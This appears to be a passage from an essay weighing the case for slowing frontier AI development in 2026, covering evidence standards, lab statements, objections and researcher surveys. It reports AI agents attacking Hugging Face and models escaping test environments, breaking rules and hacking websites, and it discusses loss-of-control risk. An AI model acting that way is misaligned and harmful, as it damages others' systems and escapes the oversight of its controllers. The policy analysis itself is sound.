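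*An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds a six-month pause to a version of Jones's model with 30% growth and a 1% annual risk, which the pause lowers to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improves welfare only if extra consumption keeps most of its value as people get richer and either the planner cares a lot about the future or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. Where it reduces welfare, the loss is around 0.4%. The post also tried to find the best length of pause, but its author later discovered an error in the code, and the corrected version favours a pause in some cases where the original did not. The results depend on a guess about what researchers would achieve in six months, and the post warns against taking the numbers literally.

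### How much evidence to demand

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

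Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that governments should base their rules on credible evidence and write rules that produce more of it. Governments could, for example, monitor harm after a product's release, protect outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith, and require companies to disclose more about their safety practices.

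Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence can delay protection. It leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, and industries have used it to put off regulation. Tobacco companies called for more research in the 1960s, as fossil fuel companies did in the 1980s. These cases show that a demand for evidence can be a tactic, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because people remember them for dangers that turned out to be real. There was also already considerable data on smokers' deaths in the 1960s, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

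The two sides recommend much the same first step. Casper and colleagues think regulation should begin by helping people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 goals of this kind. The remaining disagreement between the two sides matters most for expensive measures. Modest evidence is enough to justify trying an inexpensive disclosure rule that a legislature can repeal, but a halt that costs 300 times as much as the programme needs far more.

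### The 2026 debate on pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

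This is an argument from option value, and the loss table shows how strong it is. If a government could not enforce a halt, the safety programme would still be its best option even if it knew for certain that AI was dangerous. With a 10% probability of danger, perfect knowledge would then be worth only 0.9 units, compared with 30 if the government could enforce a halt. Tools for slowing development make research on the danger more valuable, and vice versa.

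Noahpinion, an economics blog, identifies three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an ability to slow it down is a good response. Disagreement over the first claim, a forecast, explains part of the dispute. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, suggests that most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents want, but hope to avoid a far greater acceleration that their opponents don't expect. Someone who doesn't expect that acceleration should think the tools for slowing AI research will probably go unused, which makes them less valuable but also makes a slowdown less of a concern.

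The option to act later is worth something only if people will use it. According to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds at which their models would call for caution, then moved them as competition increased. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view in the industry that no company can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. A plan to wait for a warning before acting is therefore weak if it depends on companies acting against their own interests when the warning comes.

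By 12 September, Amodei no longer wanted to wait. That day, he called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He acknowledged that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

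In 2023, when Elon Musk, Bengio and others signed a letter calling for a six-month pause, Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown because models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well. He compares using them to study the dangers of later systems to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

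This is a sensible account of when time is valuable, because researchers learn little from a pause that comes too early, and one that comes too late can't help. His case for 2026 depends on his guesses about how much a year of research would achieve and how soon the danger will arrive. He also has a commercial interest, since a general slowdown can protect a leading company from its rivals. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, all supported him. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that in July Hassabis had already proposed a standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

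In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the United States is not that far ahead of China, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

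Amodei and Lifland both regard the danger as serious but disagree mainly about how much a year or two would achieve. In the earlier example, a pause costing 10 units had to lower q by 34 percentage points at a 10% probability of danger. A short pause might do that if researchers need only two more years, but it would barely change q if they need ten. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if people do their jobs. Lifland's estimate that researchers need many years is also an untested judgement.

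### The case against a slowdown

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Trump administration's main objection to a slowdown: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, was also hostile, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

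If one country's slowdown only lets another take the lead, the first country loses the benefits and most of the danger remains. This is a strong objection to acting alone, but a weaker one to research on how countries could verify an agreement, because that research might make the objection obsolete. The United States and China also cooperate to some extent. In September, the White House announced a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

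LeCun objects for a different reason. TVW, Washington State's public affairs network, quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will control what information people see. This is also an argument about irreversibility. A government or a few companies with the power to set the pace of AI might never give it up, so the tools that the July signatories want could keep a slowdown possible but make centralized control permanent. Time limits, court review and a narrow definition of the systems covered could reduce this danger, but each would also make a slowdown easier to evade.

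TVW also reports the complaint that talk of doom distracts people from present harms and leads to rules that favour large companies. Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments offer little support for the claim about distraction. The concern about large companies is more serious, because small developers are less able to afford auditors and embedded evaluators. It is mainly an objection to badly designed restrictions and barely applies to public research.

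Support among researchers for slowing AI development may have grown. Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is consistent with a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October. In that poll, 39.2% wanted slower development, 15.7% a temporary suspension and 25.5% the current pace, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

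The 55% total is well above the 34% who chose a slower pace in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. But with so few respondents, chance could move the 55% by about ten percentage points in either direction. The questions also differed. AI Impacts asked which pace would make respondents most optimistic, while Cybernews asked what should happen. The two polls therefore only suggest a shift in opinion.

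Support for a complete stop is still low. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute* reports a 2025 survey in which 70% of AI researchers opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence. In the Cybernews poll, fewer than one in six respondents wanted even a temporary suspension, and 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. In the 2024 survey by O'Donovan's team, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, according to Tech Brew (2025), though researchers can expect AI to do good and still want it to arrive more slowly.

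### Whether the year's incidents narrowed the disagreement

Experts now agree on more of the facts. According to Business Standard, earlier debates were mostly about hypothetical systems, whereas the incidents of 2026 involved existing models in real computer networks. TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) reports that models escaped their test environments, broke rules and hacked websites, though there has been no major case of AI intentionally harming people. The Indian Express's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that its models will go off the rails from "very low" to "low". Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human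 extinction warning*.

But the people who changed their positions most visibly, such as Amodei, were already worried. LeCun and the White House still opposed a slowdown. Experts in the Nordic poll that Omni summarised were still deeply divided in November. No survey has collected probability estimates from the same people before and after the summer's incidents.

The same evidence can widen a disagreement about risk. Suppose that two experts put the risk at 0.1% and 10%, and both think that an incident like the Hugging Face attack is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is benign. Each should triple her odds. The first moves to 0.3% and the second to 25%, so the gap between them grows from about 10 percentage points to about 25. But the first expert's estimate is now above the 0.25% threshold at which the programme in the loss table is worth funding, so the two would agree to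 fund it. Even at 25%, neither would support a permanent halt, but the second would accept a more expensive pause than before.

The experts may also disagree about what the incident shows. Alberto mentions that the year's hacks could be explained by autonomous behaviour by a technology that nobody can control, or by ordinary negligence across the industry. Someone who blames negligence will think the attack was almost as likely if AI is benign, so she should hardly change her estimate of the risk. Researchers could test these explanations by giving agents similar tasks with clear limits in secure environments, then counting how often they still try to break out. If the attempts nearly disappear, negligence is the better explanation of the summer's attacks, but if they continue, a sceptic who blamed negligence has a reason to raise her estimate.
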